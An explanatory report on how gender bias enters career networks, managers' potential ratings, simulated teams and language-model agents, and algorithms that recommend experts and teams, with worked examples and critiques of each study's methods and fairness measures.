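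According to Harvard Business Review, men and women at one company had the same number of contacts, spent equal time with senior leaders and received equal performance evaluations, yet the women advanced less. The Next Web (2017) quotes the researchers' conclusion that the difference in promotion rates came from how the company treated women, not from how women behaved.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Even if half of the badge wearers were women, a sample of 100 would often miss a behavioural difference smaller than about half a standard deviation. Badges and calendars also do not record who asked for a promotion or what people talked about. Humanyze, which ran the study, sells this kind of analysis, and the firm was its client, according to People Matters' *What an experiment with sensors reveal about gender diversity*. The study is still useful evidence against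 the claim that women at this firm simply had too few contacts.

Who a person's contacts are can matter as well as how many they have. A 1985 study by Daniel Brass examined the networks in one organisation, where men and women formed two largely separate groups. People in more central positions were seen as more influential, and promotions were associated with being central among the men and among the organisation's most powerful people. A woman could therefore be central among the women but have little connection to the people who decided on promotions.

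Ibarra (1992) found a similar split in an advertising firm. Men had ties mostly to other men, for both friendship and help with work. Women went to other women for friendship and support but to men for help with work. After adjusting for other differences between men and women, Ibarra found that women were as central as men in the firm's overall networks. But men gained more network advantage than women from similar attributes and positions.

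This leaves two possible reasons for a career gap. Men and women may have different networks, or the same network may benefit men more. Woehler, Cullen-Lester and colleagues (2020) reviewed the evidence in *Whether, How, and Why Networks Influence Men's and Women's Career Success* and found that the explanation depends on the network feature. Men's and women's networks are similar in size, and size benefits both equally. Their networks differ in the share of male contacts, and having male contacts also benefits men and women differently. Men and women have similar numbers of openings between separate groups in their networks, but benefit from them differently. Advice to "network more" therefore does not address the gap if it only adds contacts.

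Another approach is to record how people respond to someone. For *Gender Differences in Economics Seminars*, Dupas, Handlan and colleagues (2025) used human observers and audio software to collect data on every exchange between speaker and audience at thousands of economics talks. In an earlier version from 2021, covering hundreds of talks, women received more questions than men, and the questions were more often patronising or hostile. Comparing talks in the same seminar series rules out some explanations, such as a department's combative culture, but not differences between the papers presented.

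Duan, Freeman and McNeese (2026), in *Beyond a Neutral Tool or Teammate*, interviewed 30 people who work in AI, 22 of them women, about teams where men outnumber women. The interviews confirmed that women face gender-related problems in these teams. Participants saw ways that AI could help, but also worried that it might reinforce stereotypes or become a form of surveillance. Because the researchers looked for people with experience of such teams, the interviews cannot show how common the problems are.

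### Who gets asked to join a grant team

Network ties matter most directly when people choose their own teammates. Pezzoni and Visentin (2022), in *Gender bias in team formation*, studied 329 teams that applied to the European Science Foundation for research funding between 2006 and 2010. A project leader had to recruit other scientists, called principal investigators, from at least two countries. The data include failed applications, whereas studies of published papers cover only the teams that succeeded.

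A low share of women in these teams could mean just that few women worked in the field. Pezzoni and Visentin therefore built a comparison group of scientists each leader could plausibly have invited. They started with the leader's past co-authors, researchers the leader had cited, and people in the chosen investigators' departments. They then kept those with relevant expertise and matched each chosen investigator to the person with the most similar publications, career length and network.

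Women were 17.5% of the 1,260 chosen investigators and 22.6% of the comparison group. If the teams had matched the comparison group, they would have included about 64 more women.

| Project leader | Women among those chosen | Women in the comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 15.8% | 22.9% | −7.1 points |
| Woman | 27.5% | 20.5% | +7.0 points |

Pezzoni and Visentin conclude that the bias exists only under male leaders, because the difference under female leaders is not statistically significant. But the differences under male and female leaders are the same size in opposite directions. Only about 170 of the investigators were on teams led by women, so the estimate for those teams is imprecise. A rough calculation puts it between 2 points fewer women than in the comparison group and 16 points more. The data are therefore consistent with homophily among both men and women,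 which hurts women more when most leaders are men.

Women's own choices can also explain part of the result. The researchers could see who joined but not who was invited, so some women may have declined, perhaps because they had more duties at home or more invitations than they could accept. On the other hand, the matching could hide some bias. If other scientists had left a woman out of earlier projects, she would have fewer publications and co-authors, and the method would compare her with less successful men.

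### What a tool would learn from these records

A team-formation tool that learns from data needs examples of people who were good choices, and records like these are an obvious source. A tool could realistically learn from ratings like the retail chain's, since Benson and colleagues list Workday, SAP and PeopleSoft among the personnel programs that include the Nine Box. These programs let managers sort candidates by potential.

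Suppose a company wants to shortlist future project leaders from its staff of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, whose ratings follow the same pattern as the retail chain's. The table uses the rounded shares from the 2025 appendix.

| Rule for the shortlist | Men | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high potential | 410 | 350 | 46% |
| Top performance | 240 | 270 | 53% |
| Top performance and at least medium potential | 120 | 110 | 48% |

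The employees are the same in each row, but the selection rule determines whether women are a majority or a minority of the shortlist. A program trained to predict potential ratings would produce a shortlist close to the one in the first row, because those ratings reflect the managers' doubts about women.

Deleting the gender column would not solve this. The program could still pick up the pattern from anything that differs between men and women, such as department, past job titles or a gap for parental leave. Testing its accuracy against the same managers' ratings would not reveal the problem either, because the program would score better the more closely it copied their bias.

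Using promotions as the measure of success instead would not help much. In the retail chain, the annual promotion rate for top performers with low potential ratings was 8% for men and 6% for women, compared with 17% and 15% for medium performers with medium potential ratings. The program would learn that potential ratings matter more than performance. It would also have no record of how well the women who missed out would have managed, because the company never promoted them. A promotion also adds leadership experience to a person's file, making them look like a stronger candidate for the next team.

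One response is to leave potential ratings out of promotion decisions. Benson and colleagues estimate that this would nearly close the promotion gap but lower the expected performance of the people promoted, since the ratings contain some information. They found that raising the potential ratings of women with top performance ratings would close the gap and also raise expected performance. But managers who knew about the adjustment might respond by rating women lower, and the performance estimates also depend on managers' ratings.

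Peer votes have a different flaw, because the students' votes for the most influential member depended on the team's gender mix. The same woman would on average have received a lower score in a mostly male team than in a mostly female one. A tool that stored her score without the team's gender mix would attribute the difference to the woman herself.

Contact and meeting records don't rely on opinions, but someone still has to interpret them. *Human Capital Visualization using Speech Amount during Meetings* (2025) proposes treating differences in how much people speak as signs of their power and influence. In the mostly male student teams, however, women who spoke more did not gain influence as men did, so the same amount of speech would mean different things for men and women. Read AI, which sells meeting software, also reports that in hybrid meetings people in the room speak five times as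 much as those who join remotely. A tool trained on such records to find influential people could favour those who attend in person.

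## Simulated teams and how bias in influence can be learned

The retail chain's records show that managers underrated women's potential, but not how they came to do so. A researcher can't rerun the company's history without men's early advantages to test whether those advantages were the cause, but can run this kind of test on a simulated team.

In an agent-based simulation, a programmer writes rules for individual agents, lets them interact many times and observes the resulting pattern. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the aim as finding out what global structure emerges from local interactions. An agent can be a few lines of code or a language model.

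In a simulation, the programmer can give some agents a head start and know that they are no more able than the rest, which is never possible with employees. But the results hold only for the rules in the program. A simulation can prove that those rules are enough to produce a bias, but testing whether people follow them requires an experiment with people.

### Seven agents on a landscape

Smith, Heuschkel and colleagues (2023), in *Constructing and deconstructing bias*, simulated teams of seven agents that search a map for its highest point. The map has 1,000 by 1,000 positions, and an agent's reward is the height of the position it occupies. The map has many peaks, so an agent that only climbs can get stuck on a low one.

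Each agent has four traits, which are numbers between 0 and 0.1:

- **Imitation** sets how often the agent moves to a colleague's position.
- **Random jumps** sets how often it checks a random position, moving there if it is higher.
- **Privilege** sets where it starts. An agent with a privilege of 0.08 starts at about the 80th percentile of heights, and one with 0.03 at about the 30th.
- **Noise** has no effect on anything.

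When an agent neither imitates nor tries a random jump, it moves to a neighbouring position, usually a higher one. Only imitation and random jumps affect how well it searches. Privilege affects where it starts but not its ability to learn.

### How the agents choose whom to copy

Every agent can see its colleagues' traits and rewards, but it does not know which traits matter. It keeps a weight for each trait and uses the weights to predict how well each colleague is doing:

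predicted reward = lowest reward in the team + Σ (weight of the trait × colleague's value on it)

The actual reward is an average over past steps in which recent ones count for more, so a step from seven rounds ago counts about half as much as the latest. The agent compares its predictions with the actual rewards and corrects its weights by gradient descent, a standard way of reducing errors in small steps:

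w ← w − 0.1 × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the average squared error across colleagues. Working out the derivative gives a rule that is easier to follow:

new weight = old weight + 0.1 × 2 × average of (prediction error × colleague's value on the trait)

where the prediction error is the actual reward minus the predicted one. A colleague's influence then grows in proportion to the weighted sum of their traits. When an agent imitates, it strongly favours whoever has the most influence. If one colleague's share of influence is five percentage points larger than another's, the agent is about 150 times as likely to copy the first.

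Suppose Carla is watching Ben and Ana, and only privilege and random jumps count. Ben has a privilege of 0.08 and a jump rate of 0.02. Ana has a privilege of 0.03 and a jump rate of 0.08, so she is the better searcher but starts lower. Ben's reward is 0.80 and Ana's is 0.30.

Carla's weights begin at zero, so she predicts the lowest reward, 0.30, for both. She is right about Ana, but her prediction for Ben is 0.50 too low. Her new weights are

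privilege: 0 + 0.1 × 2 × (0.50 × 0.08 + 0 × 0.03) ÷ 2 = 0.004

random jumps: 0 + 0.1 × 2 × (0.50 × 0.02 + 0 × 0.08) ÷ 2 = 0.001

After one step, Carla gives privilege four times as much credit as she gives random jumps. She gives Ana's skill no credit, because she had made no error about Ana to correct.

Carla started without prejudice, and her predictions are becoming more accurate because Ben really is doing better. But she wrongly credits his position to a trait that will not help him find a higher peak.

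### Learned bias from a head start

Smith and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 150 steps on each of three landscapes. The agents began without bias, but by about step 25 they weighted privilege heavily. The weight on random jumps kept growing as jumps proved useful, while the weight on imitation fell.

The timing makes sense because jump rates average 0.05, which means a typical agent tries about one random jump in its first 25 steps. Until then, most agents are still on a peak near where they started, so starting position is a good guide to who is doing well.

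This result fits expectation states theory and fills a gap in it. The theory mostly takes status beliefs as given, and the simulation shows how such a belief could form, even among agents that only try to predict well.

However, the simulation leaves out the theory's self-confirming process. Being copied or ignored neither helps nor hurts a simulated agent, which may be why the weight on privilege eventually falls even if nobody intervenes. The bias could last longer where influence brings opportunities.

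### Testing the mentoring remedy

Partway through each run, Smith and colleagues introduced mentors. At every step, each agent with a privilege below 0.05 had a 20% chance of getting one. The weight on privilege then fell much faster than without mentors, and the weight on imitation began to rise. But the agents still gave more weight to privilege than to noise.

The mentors worked because the researchers designed them to be the kind of example the agents lacked. Each had low privilege, high values on the two useful traits and a reward above 90% of all the heights on the map. The effect is clear if Carla, whose own privilege is low, repeats her first update with a mentor as a third colleague. The mentor's reward is 0.95 and its jump rate is 0.08.

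| Whom Carla learns from | Weight on privilege | Weight on random jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Ben and Ana | 0.0040 | 0.0010 |
| Ben, Ana and a mentor with a privilege of 0.03 | 0.0040 | 0.0041 |
| Ben, Ana and a mentor with a privilege of 0.08 | 0.0061 | 0.0041 |

One unprivileged mentor is enough to make the two weights equal, but with an equally able mentor from a privileged background, the weight on privilege is still about 50% higher than the other. A company that recruits mentors from its senior staff may get mostly privileged ones, since the bias has already affected who became senior.

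The agents see only their mentors' traits and rewards, and never copy the mentors or get help from them. The remedy is therefore closer to hearing about successful people from disadvantaged groups than to mentoring in most companies.

Only the less privileged agents, about half of the team, learn from mentors. Smith and colleagues report average weights, which could fall a good deal even if the privileged agents changed little. They also do not report whether the team copied less privileged agents more often, as a fairer choice of leader would require.

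The simulations included no people, who may not correct their errors as reliably as the agents do. The retail chain's managers, for instance, underrated women's potential again the next year. People can also treat a successful woman as an exception, which the agents cannot do. A fair test would show some randomly chosen teams the records of able people from disadvantaged groups, then track whom each team follows.

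### A hiring game with no real differences

There is better evidence that people can learn a bias from early luck. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2021) traces stereotypes to people exploring too little. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares people with language models in a hiring game from this line of research.

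The player fills 40 vacancies for jobs such as doctor or janitor, choosing each time among four applicants from invented groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. After each choice, the player learns whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player does not know this.

People tended to repeat hiring choices that had worked. If a Tufa succeeded as a doctor, they hired more Tufas as doctors, and they later rated some groups as more competent or trustworthy than others. Players can expect 36 successful hires out of 40 whoever they choose, so nothing in the game corrects this pattern and only the applicants lose by it.

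Wu and colleagues measured how strongly players sorted the groups into four job types. Their index is 0 if every group is spread evenly across the types and 2 if each group does only one type. Random hiring gives about 0.25, because chance leaves some unevenness over only 40 hires. People scored 0.84 and the leading language models of early 2025 averaged 1.39. Newer and larger models scored higher than their predecessors.

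Which group ended up in which job varied from run to run, so the models were not simply repeating a stereotype from their training text. Asking them to reason in writing before choosing helped only a little. Cutting the success rate to 10% made them try more groups, presumably because a first hire then usually fails. Telling them to aim for diversity as well as successful hires was the most reliable remedy.

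People in the game come to treat a meaningless group label as a sign of competence, which makes the label a new status characteristic. But the game has one manager and no team, so it cannot show who gains influence among colleagues.

### Stereotypes from randomly assigned tasks

*Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (Guo and Xu, 2026) applied the same idea to a simulated workplace. Language-model agents with numbers for names were randomly assigned jobs, each with an 80% chance of success. They saw one another's results, exchanged messages and finally described which jobs suited each colleague. In some runs, a "boss" agent then took over assigning the jobs, based on the record so far.

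Within a single run, the agents came to associate particular colleagues with particular jobs. These associations averaged out across runs, so they came from what happened in each run. When Guo and Xu gave the agents ages, genders and descriptions of their looks instead of numbers, the associations no longer averaged out, and they matched common stereotypes.

The main index multiplies the share of the most common category by the natural logarithm of the number of categories. It averaged about 0.7 with random assignment and 0.9 with a boss. If the categories are the four types of job in the experiment, these averages correspond to the most common type having a share of about 51% with random assignment and 65% with a boss.

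Chance alone could produce much of this. Suppose the agents had no stereotypes and only reported what each colleague had done. After four random jobs, the most common type of job would make up 53% of a colleague's record on average, which gives an index of 0.74. After sixteen jobs, the index would still be about 0.5. A boss that kept giving each agent the same type of job would raise the index further, even if every agent described the record accurately. Guo and Xu would need to subtract this baseline to show how much the agents were stereotyping.

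A language model also read the logs and judged whether strong stereotypes had formed. On this measure the boss made no consistent difference. Strong stereotypes formed in 100% of runs with a boss and 94% without one for GPT models, 90% in both cases for Claude, and 96% with a boss and 98% without one for Gemini. It is safest to conclude only that a boss can make the effects of early luck last.

Studies also disagree on whether conversation between agents spreads stereotypes. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) reports that stereotypes spread mainly in the first exchange, probably because the agents already share them. In *CuriousTogether* (2026), by contrast, interacting agents gave stereotyped answers less often than single agents did (33% versus 55% with one model, and 27% versus 66% with another). Conversation may help agents correct one another when their views differ, but this is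 less likely when they start with the same stereotype.

### Status labels and capability

Barkett's experiment, in which a "junior trainee" deferred more than a "senior expert", adapts the standard test of expectation states theory. Two language models separately rate how positive a film review is, from 0 to 1. Each is told about its partner, sees the partner's rating and can then revise its own. Barkett counts a model as deferring if its rating moves more than 0.01 towards the partner's. The table gives the results of about 500 trials per row, with the gap in percentage points.

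| Pair | Labels | First model deferred | Second model deferred | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% | 1.6 |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | First is senior | 24.1% | 59.2% | 35.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo | First is senior | 37.1% | 77.6% | 40.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo | Second is senior | 77.1% | 74.1% | −3.0 |

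The 35.1-point gap between equally capable models may be weaker support for the theory than its size suggests, because the status labels came with a statement of whose judgement took precedence. Barkett's models may simply have been following that instruction, whereas people in the original experiments deferred to higher-status partners without being told to. An earlier version that described only the partners' credentials produced a gap of 6 points, which could be chance.

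Barkett also concludes that capability outweighs labels, because the weaker model in a mixed pair deferred much more than copies of GPT-4.1 nano did with each other. But when the two models in a mixed pair had equal labels, the stronger one deferred almost as much as the weaker one, so capability alone created almost no hierarchy.

Two copies of the same model may often give the same rating, which leaves neither with anything to defer to. Different models probably disagree more often, which could explain the high deference rates in mixed pairs. The human experiments avoid this problem by counting only disagreements. GPT-3.5 Turbo also deferred in 74% to 78% of trials under every label, so the labels may have had no effect.

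*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) reports a result closer to the theory's account of how status works. Agents that made more proposals gained more authority over the group's decisions, and status seemed to matter mainly because it led agents to propose more. A statistical model explained about 10% of the variation in authority without the number of proposals and 69% with it. This is a correlation, though, and agents with authority may also find it easier to make proposals.

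### Trusting and yielding to different groups

In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2025) tested whether language models treat personas differently. They wrote the agents' opening arguments in advance, told one agent that it was, for example, a woman or a White person, and measured how often a partner with no persona adopted its position. Only the persona changed, as in the sales meeting with Eric and Erica. The table shows these rates for debates on political, ethical and social claims.

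| Model | Man | Woman | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.6% | 77.0% | 66.4% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.7% | 80.4% | 72.5% | 82.1% |

Expectation states theory would predict the opposite, because men and White people usually have higher status in the societies it describes. The pattern was less consistent on graduate-level science questions, where DeepSeek trusted men slightly more than women.

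Li and colleagues also say that personas of men and White people gave way more easily. This was true in much of the science task, but in the debates GPT-4o and Gemini gave way slightly more with personas of women than with personas of men.

The paper compares the low trust in men and White people with public distrust of elites. Another possibility is that training meant to prevent discrimination overcorrects. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the models are now old, so newer ones may behave differently.

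The bias also affected whether the agents got the right answer. When GPT-4o pairs agreed on a science question, they were right 67% of the time if the Black persona had started with the correct answer and the White persona with a wrong one. With the personas swapped, they were right 58% of the time. Gemini pairs showed a similar gap, but groups of four Gemini agents did better when the White personas started with the correct answer.

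Agents were usually easier to persuade when the other agent shared their persona. This fits social identity theory better than expectation states theory, since the advantage comes from belonging to the same group rather than from a group's general standing.

Something similar can happen without assigned arguments. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) studied Chirper.ai, a social media site whose users are all chatbots. The chatbots tended to follow others whose posts used similarly masculine or feminine language. In the first eight weeks, the odds of a new follow were 17.5% lower when two chatbots differed by one standard deviation on this measure. The preference reversed for some of the following months, although the network stayed sorted by gender all year. The study is observational, and another language model scored the posts,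 so the scores may themselves reflect stereotypes.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Smith's simulation uses simple rules that anyone can check, and a sceptic can change a number and run it again. Nobody can inspect the rules a language model agent follows in the same way. Barkett acknowledges that the models have almost certainly read about the original status experiments, so they may reproduce a known result without going through the process that causes it in people.

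Qian and colleagues found that some models copied the gender bias of human groups while another masked it, so a researcher's choice of model could also determine whether a simulation shows that bias. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) cites a finding that 90% of studies of language-model societies break at least one principle of validity.

All of this matters less if the team will consist of AI agents. A company that has several language models work together can learn directly from an experiment like Barkett's, provided that it uses the same models and instructions. Applying the results to human teams requires separate evidence.

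*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* also notes that earlier studies of repeated interaction did not separate the effect of a group label from the effect of the agents' past dealings with one another. This distinction matters for team formation because hiding a label does not remove the effects of early luck already in the records.

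## Audits of algorithms that recommend experts and teams

Programs that recommend experts learn from records of past teams, which can reflect early luck and bias. Researchers can audit such a program by running it on old data, such as film credits, and counting whom it recommends. No one chooses from the recommendations in such an audit, so the result depends only on the program and its data.

### How a neural team recommender works

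A neural team recommender is a neural network, a program that learns from examples, in this case past teams. Much of the research comes from a group led by computer scientist Hossein Fani. *Adaptive Loss-based Curricula for Neural Team Recommendation* (Barzegar, Kurepa and Fani, 2025) describes a simple version trained on dblp, a database of computer science papers, and imdb, a database of films. A paper's authors count as a team, and its topics count as the required skills. For a film, the team is the cast and crew, and the required skills are the genres.

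The input is a list, v, with a 1 for each skill the project needs and a 0 for every other skill. The network turns this into 128 intermediate numbers, h, and then into a raw score, z, for each expert:

h = π(θ₁v + b₁)

z = θ₂h + b₂

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The network learns the numbers in θ and b. The fixed function π lets it represent more than straight-line relationships. A raw score of −0.4 becomes a probability of 40%, and −2.9 becomes about 5%. The program ranks every expert in the database by probability and recommends as many from the top as the team needs.

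During training, the program calculates these probabilities for a past team and compares them with the team's actual members. It then adjusts θ and b slightly so that members score higher and everyone else scores lower, and moves on to the next team.

### Why it favours people who appear often

Suppose a company's records contain 100 projects that needed statistics and nothing else. Ben worked on 40 of them and Ana on 5. The input is the same every time, so the program has to give Ben one probability, p, for all 100 projects. The standard training error for Ben is

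−[40 × log p + 60 × log(1 − p)]

which is smallest when p = 0.40. For Ana, the best value is 0.05. The program has learned how often managers chose each person, which is a good guide to skill only if managers chose well.

Ranking then widens the gap. Managers chose Ben 40% of the time, but if nobody in the records has more projects than he does, the program recommends him first for all of the next 100 projects that need one statistician.

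The film data come close to this case. After the researchers removed sparse records, 15,180 of the 32,059 films had a single genre, and there were only 23 genres. A trained program can therefore produce at most 23 different lists for those films, so it can do little more than name the people who work most in each genre.

The program's training data also includes no real failures, because the standard datasets lack unsuccessful teams (Saeedi, Kobti and Fani, 2026, *Learning Collaborative Teams via Social Information Retrieval*). Researchers instead invent groups and label them unsuccessful. According to Barzegar and colleagues, one method is more likely to choose groups of popular experts, which should lower those experts' scores slightly.

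### Two measures of fairness

Demographic parity requires a program to recommend people from each group at the same rate, whatever their skills. Equality of opportunity requires equal rates only among qualified people.

Suppose a program ranks eight people for a project that needs four trained statisticians.

| Rank | Name | Gender | Past projects | Trained in statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben | Man | 40 | Yes |
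| 2 | David | Man | 25 | Yes |
| 3 | Farid | Man | 18 | No |
| 4 | Carla | Woman | 12 | Yes |
| 5 | Ivan | Man | 9 | Yes |
| 6 | Ana | Woman | 5 | Yes |
| 7 | Ema | Woman | 3 | Yes |
| 8 | Hana | Woman | 2 | No |

The first four make the shortlist, which includes 3 of the 4 men (75%) and 1 of the 4 women (25%), so it fails demographic parity by 50 percentage points. Among the trained statisticians, it includes 2 of the 3 men (67%) and 1 of the 3 women (33%), so it fails equality of opportunity by 33 points.

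Replacing Farid with Hana would achieve demographic parity, with two men and two women. It would not improve equality of opportunity, because Hana is not a statistician and Ana and Ema would still be left out. Replacing Farid with Ana would satisfy both measures.

The measures conflict when one group has more qualified people. If Carla were the only qualified woman, a list of Ben, David, Ivan and Carla would include every qualified person but still fail demographic parity.

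Equality of opportunity seems the better standard for a team that has to do a job, but that standard depends on who counts as qualified. In dblp and imdb, a person's skills are the topics or genres of their past teams. By that definition, Farid would count as a statistician after 18 projects, but a trained statistician whom nobody had picked for a team would not.

### What simple re-ranking cost

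*Bootless Application of Greedy Re-ranking Algorithms in Fair Neural Team Formation* (Loghmani and Fani, 2023) tested whether re-ranking could reduce popularity bias in the film data. It classed people as popular if they had worked on more films than the average of 62, which made 42.6% of people popular. The target was for every list to have that same proportion of popular people.

Their "greedy" methods build the list one place at a time and keep the mix close to the target throughout. With a target of half women, a greedy method would turn the invented shortlist into Ben, Carla, David and Ana.

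The researchers measured unfairness with a score called ndkl. For the first person on the list, then the first two, and so on, it calculates how far the mix is from the target:

Σ (group's share of the list × log(group's share of the list ÷ group's target share))

It then averages these values, giving more weight to the top of the list. A score of zero means a perfect match. The invented shortlist scores 0.60 before re-ranking and 0.28 afterwards. Its score can't reach zero because the first place has to go to either a man or a woman.

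The accuracy measure was NDCG at 10, which is 100% if the people who made the film fill the top places and 0% if none of them is in the top ten.

| Method | Unfairness (ndkl) | Accuracy (ndcg at 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural model | 0.232 | 1.06% |
| Neural model with greedy re-ranking | 0.028 | 0.25% |
| Random choice | 0.007 | 0.31% |

Re-ranking removed most of the popularity bias but made the model slightly less accurate than choosing people at random. Two other greedy methods did about as badly.

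Even before re-ranking, the model was only about three times as accurate as chance. To make the data manageable, the researchers kept 2,011 of about 877,000 people, dropping those with relatively few films, whom popularity bias hurts most. The "nonpopular" group therefore includes people with dozens of credits, so the test provides little evidence about newcomers.

### A looser test, and where it fails

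A later method intervenes less often. It checks each place on the list and moves someone up only where the disadvantaged group is so scarce that chance is an unlikely explanation. *Adila*, a master's thesis by Ghasr Loghmani (2024), applied this method to two large datasets for both popularity and gender.

With a target of half women and a 10% test threshold, the first four places must include at least one woman and the first ten at least three. The invented shortlist has Carla in fourth place, so it would pass unchanged. This leniency may partly explain why the thesis found that the method could reduce bias substantially without making the teams less accurate.

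The thesis also found that re-ranking alone was not enough when the data were extremely unbalanced, for example with 95% men and 5% women. One reason may be that, if the target is the 5% in the data, the test accepts a top ten with no women, because chance would produce such a list 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). It would not require a woman until place 45. With a target of 50%, the method would require three women in the first ten. If women were spread evenly through the original ranking, the third would be at about place 60, and there might be little evidence that she suited the project.

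*OpeNTF2* (Loghmani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for popularity bias in the film data. Its version of ndkl covers only the first ten places, so the values cannot be compared with those from 2023.

| Fairness target | Unfairness before | After greedy re-ranking | After the looser test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.675 | 0.166 | 0.173 |
| Equality of opportunity | 0.617 | 0.201 | 0.166 |

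Greedy re-ranking again lowered accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. With the looser test, the loss was 0.00 points on both measures of accuracy. This is surprisingly good, because both methods brought the lists about equally close to the target, and changing who is in the top ten would normally change at least a few matches. The result would be worth repeating on other data before anyone relies on it.

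### Changing how the program learns

Re-ranking leaves the program's scores as they are. Barzegar and colleagues instead changed the training, so that the program would learn to predict frequently chosen people first and rarer ones later. For each real member of a team, the usual error is −log p, where p is the probability the program gave that person. Their most successful version replaces it with

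φ × (−log p) + 0.9 × (log φ)²

where φ is whatever value makes the expression smallest. By this formula, φ is about 0.75 for someone to whom the program gave a probability of 50%, and about 0.38 for someone at 1%. The program therefore makes smaller corrections for people it finds hard to predict, and the corrections count for more as its predictions for them improve.

In the simple network, this raised accuracy (ndcg at 10) from 0.40% to 0.78% on dblp and from 1.34% to 1.51% on imdb. It also brought lists closer to the target when the target was at least half nonpopular people, but every version fell well short of a 90% target. Bayesian networks, which learn a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value, gained little or nothing.

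Another version sorted the teams beforehand from most to fewest popular members. On imdb it produced some of the fairest lists, but its accuracy was 0.37%, barely above the 0.31% for random choice. A program that has learned almost nothing will show little popularity bias, so a fairness score means little without an accuracy score.

In *Neural Shifts in Collaborative Team Recommendation*, a 2025 overview, Saeedi and Fani also describe a training method for reducing gender bias that increases the penalty when the program leaves out a woman who was on the real team. They say little work has tried to reduce bias in team recommenders, and Saeedi and colleagues still listed fairness among the open problems in 2026.

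The programs have become much more accurate. Newer ones treat people, teams and skills as points in a network and predict the missing links between a team and its members. The best one Loghmani and colleagues tested scored 43.8% on dblp and 37.4% on imdb, compared with about 2% and 1.4% for a similar network attached to an older model. But they report bias figures only for the older Bayesian models. The more accurate programs aren't necessarily fairer, because a network of past teams has more links to people who have been on many of them.

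### Experts on a question-and-answer site

Similar programs find people to ask for help. On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, an expert-finding program ranks users by how likely they are to answer a new question well. Users earn reputation points when others vote for their answers or accept them.

*Understanding and Addressing Gender Bias in Expert Finding Task* (Amendola, Passarella and colleagues, 2024) analysed six years of data. Among the 134,130 answerers whose gender the researchers could infer, 9.7% were women. Men and women did not differ significantly in how many answers they gave or how many were accepted, but men had significantly more votes and reputation. The top twenty users by reputation included no women.

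Most expert-finding programs shorten the list of candidates before ranking it, for instance by keeping only the most active users. In a smaller sample, women were 9.30% of answerers and 8.33% of the most active tenth. The researchers treat this as underrepresentation, but the most active tenth had 43 women among 516 people, where 48 would be proportional, and chance could easily produce a difference of five.

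The evidence from the full data is stronger. One program kept only users with at least 25 accepted answers and an above-average acceptance rate. Of the 4,506 who remained, 7.8% were women. That is about 88 fewer women than expected from their share of answerers, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

The researchers then adjusted this program, the most accurate of the four they had compared. In the small sample, they let it rank everyone with an accepted answer. The share of women in its lists stayed close to 9.3%, but its accuracy fell to the level of a weaker program, partly because it had to rank more than 3,500 people instead of 130. In the full data, they removed only the rule about acceptance rates, which increased the pool to 8,403 people but left the share of women in it about the same. The ranked lists still matched women's share of answerers from about the twentieth place down.

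Amendola and colleagues call a program fair if its results have the same gender balance as the site. By that standard, a program that recommends nine men for every woman is fair if the site has the same ratio. The standard is reasonable for judging whether the program makes the imbalance worse, but it doesn't address why so few of the people answering questions are women.

### Suggested contacts

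Social networks and some workplace tools suggest people to connect with, often by counting shared contacts. In 2018, Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau used Instagram data and a mathematical model to argue that such suggestions can worsen the underrepresentation of women among the best-connected users. In their model, suggestions widen the gap beyond what the network would develop by itself when one group is a minority, people tend to connect with others like themselves (homophily), and people tend to follow those who are already popular.

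Homophily affects who sees whom, even when everyone has the same number of contacts. Suppose a company has 80 men and 20 women, each with ten contacts. A man knows nine men and one woman, and a woman knows four men and six women. The average number of contacts that two people share is then

- 0.95 for two men
- 0.75 for a man and a woman
- 1.58 for two women

A tool that ranks suggestions by shared contacts tends to show men to men and women to women. The effects cancel out across the whole company, because the average man and the average woman each share a total of 90 contacts with their colleagues. But if most project leaders are men, as in the grant teams that Pezzoni and Visentin studied, women are less visible to the people who choose teams.

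Amendola and colleagues found that homophily can also help a minority. Their program links users who answer similar questions. For a new question, it starts from people who have answered similar ones, then follows links at random, favouring stronger ones. The starting points tended to overrepresent men, but the people reached through links tended to overrepresent women. Women more often had links to other women, and their links were stronger on average, so after reaching one woman the program was likely to reach others. Most of the imbalances were small, and the links represent similar answers, so the result may not apply to networks of friends or colleagues.

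### Three rounds of recommendation

An audit usually tests one round of recommendations. In practice, each round changes the records for the next.

Suppose four analysts are equally able, but Ben has worked on six projects, David on five, Ana on four and Carla on three. The women have had 7 of the 18 past assignments, or 39%. Ten new projects each need one analyst. A tool ranks the four by number of past projects, and managers choose the first name five times, the second three times, the third twice and the last never.

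After one round, Ben has 11 projects, David 8, Ana 6 and Carla still 3. The order has not changed, so the same thing happens in the next two rounds, and the totals become 21, 14, 10 and 3. The table shows the women's share of all places so far under this rule and three others.

| How the tool orders the names | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By past projects | 39% | 32% | 29% | 27% |
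| So that choices match past shares | 39% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Ben first, then women and men in turn | 39% | 36% | 34% | 33% |
| At random (average result) | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |

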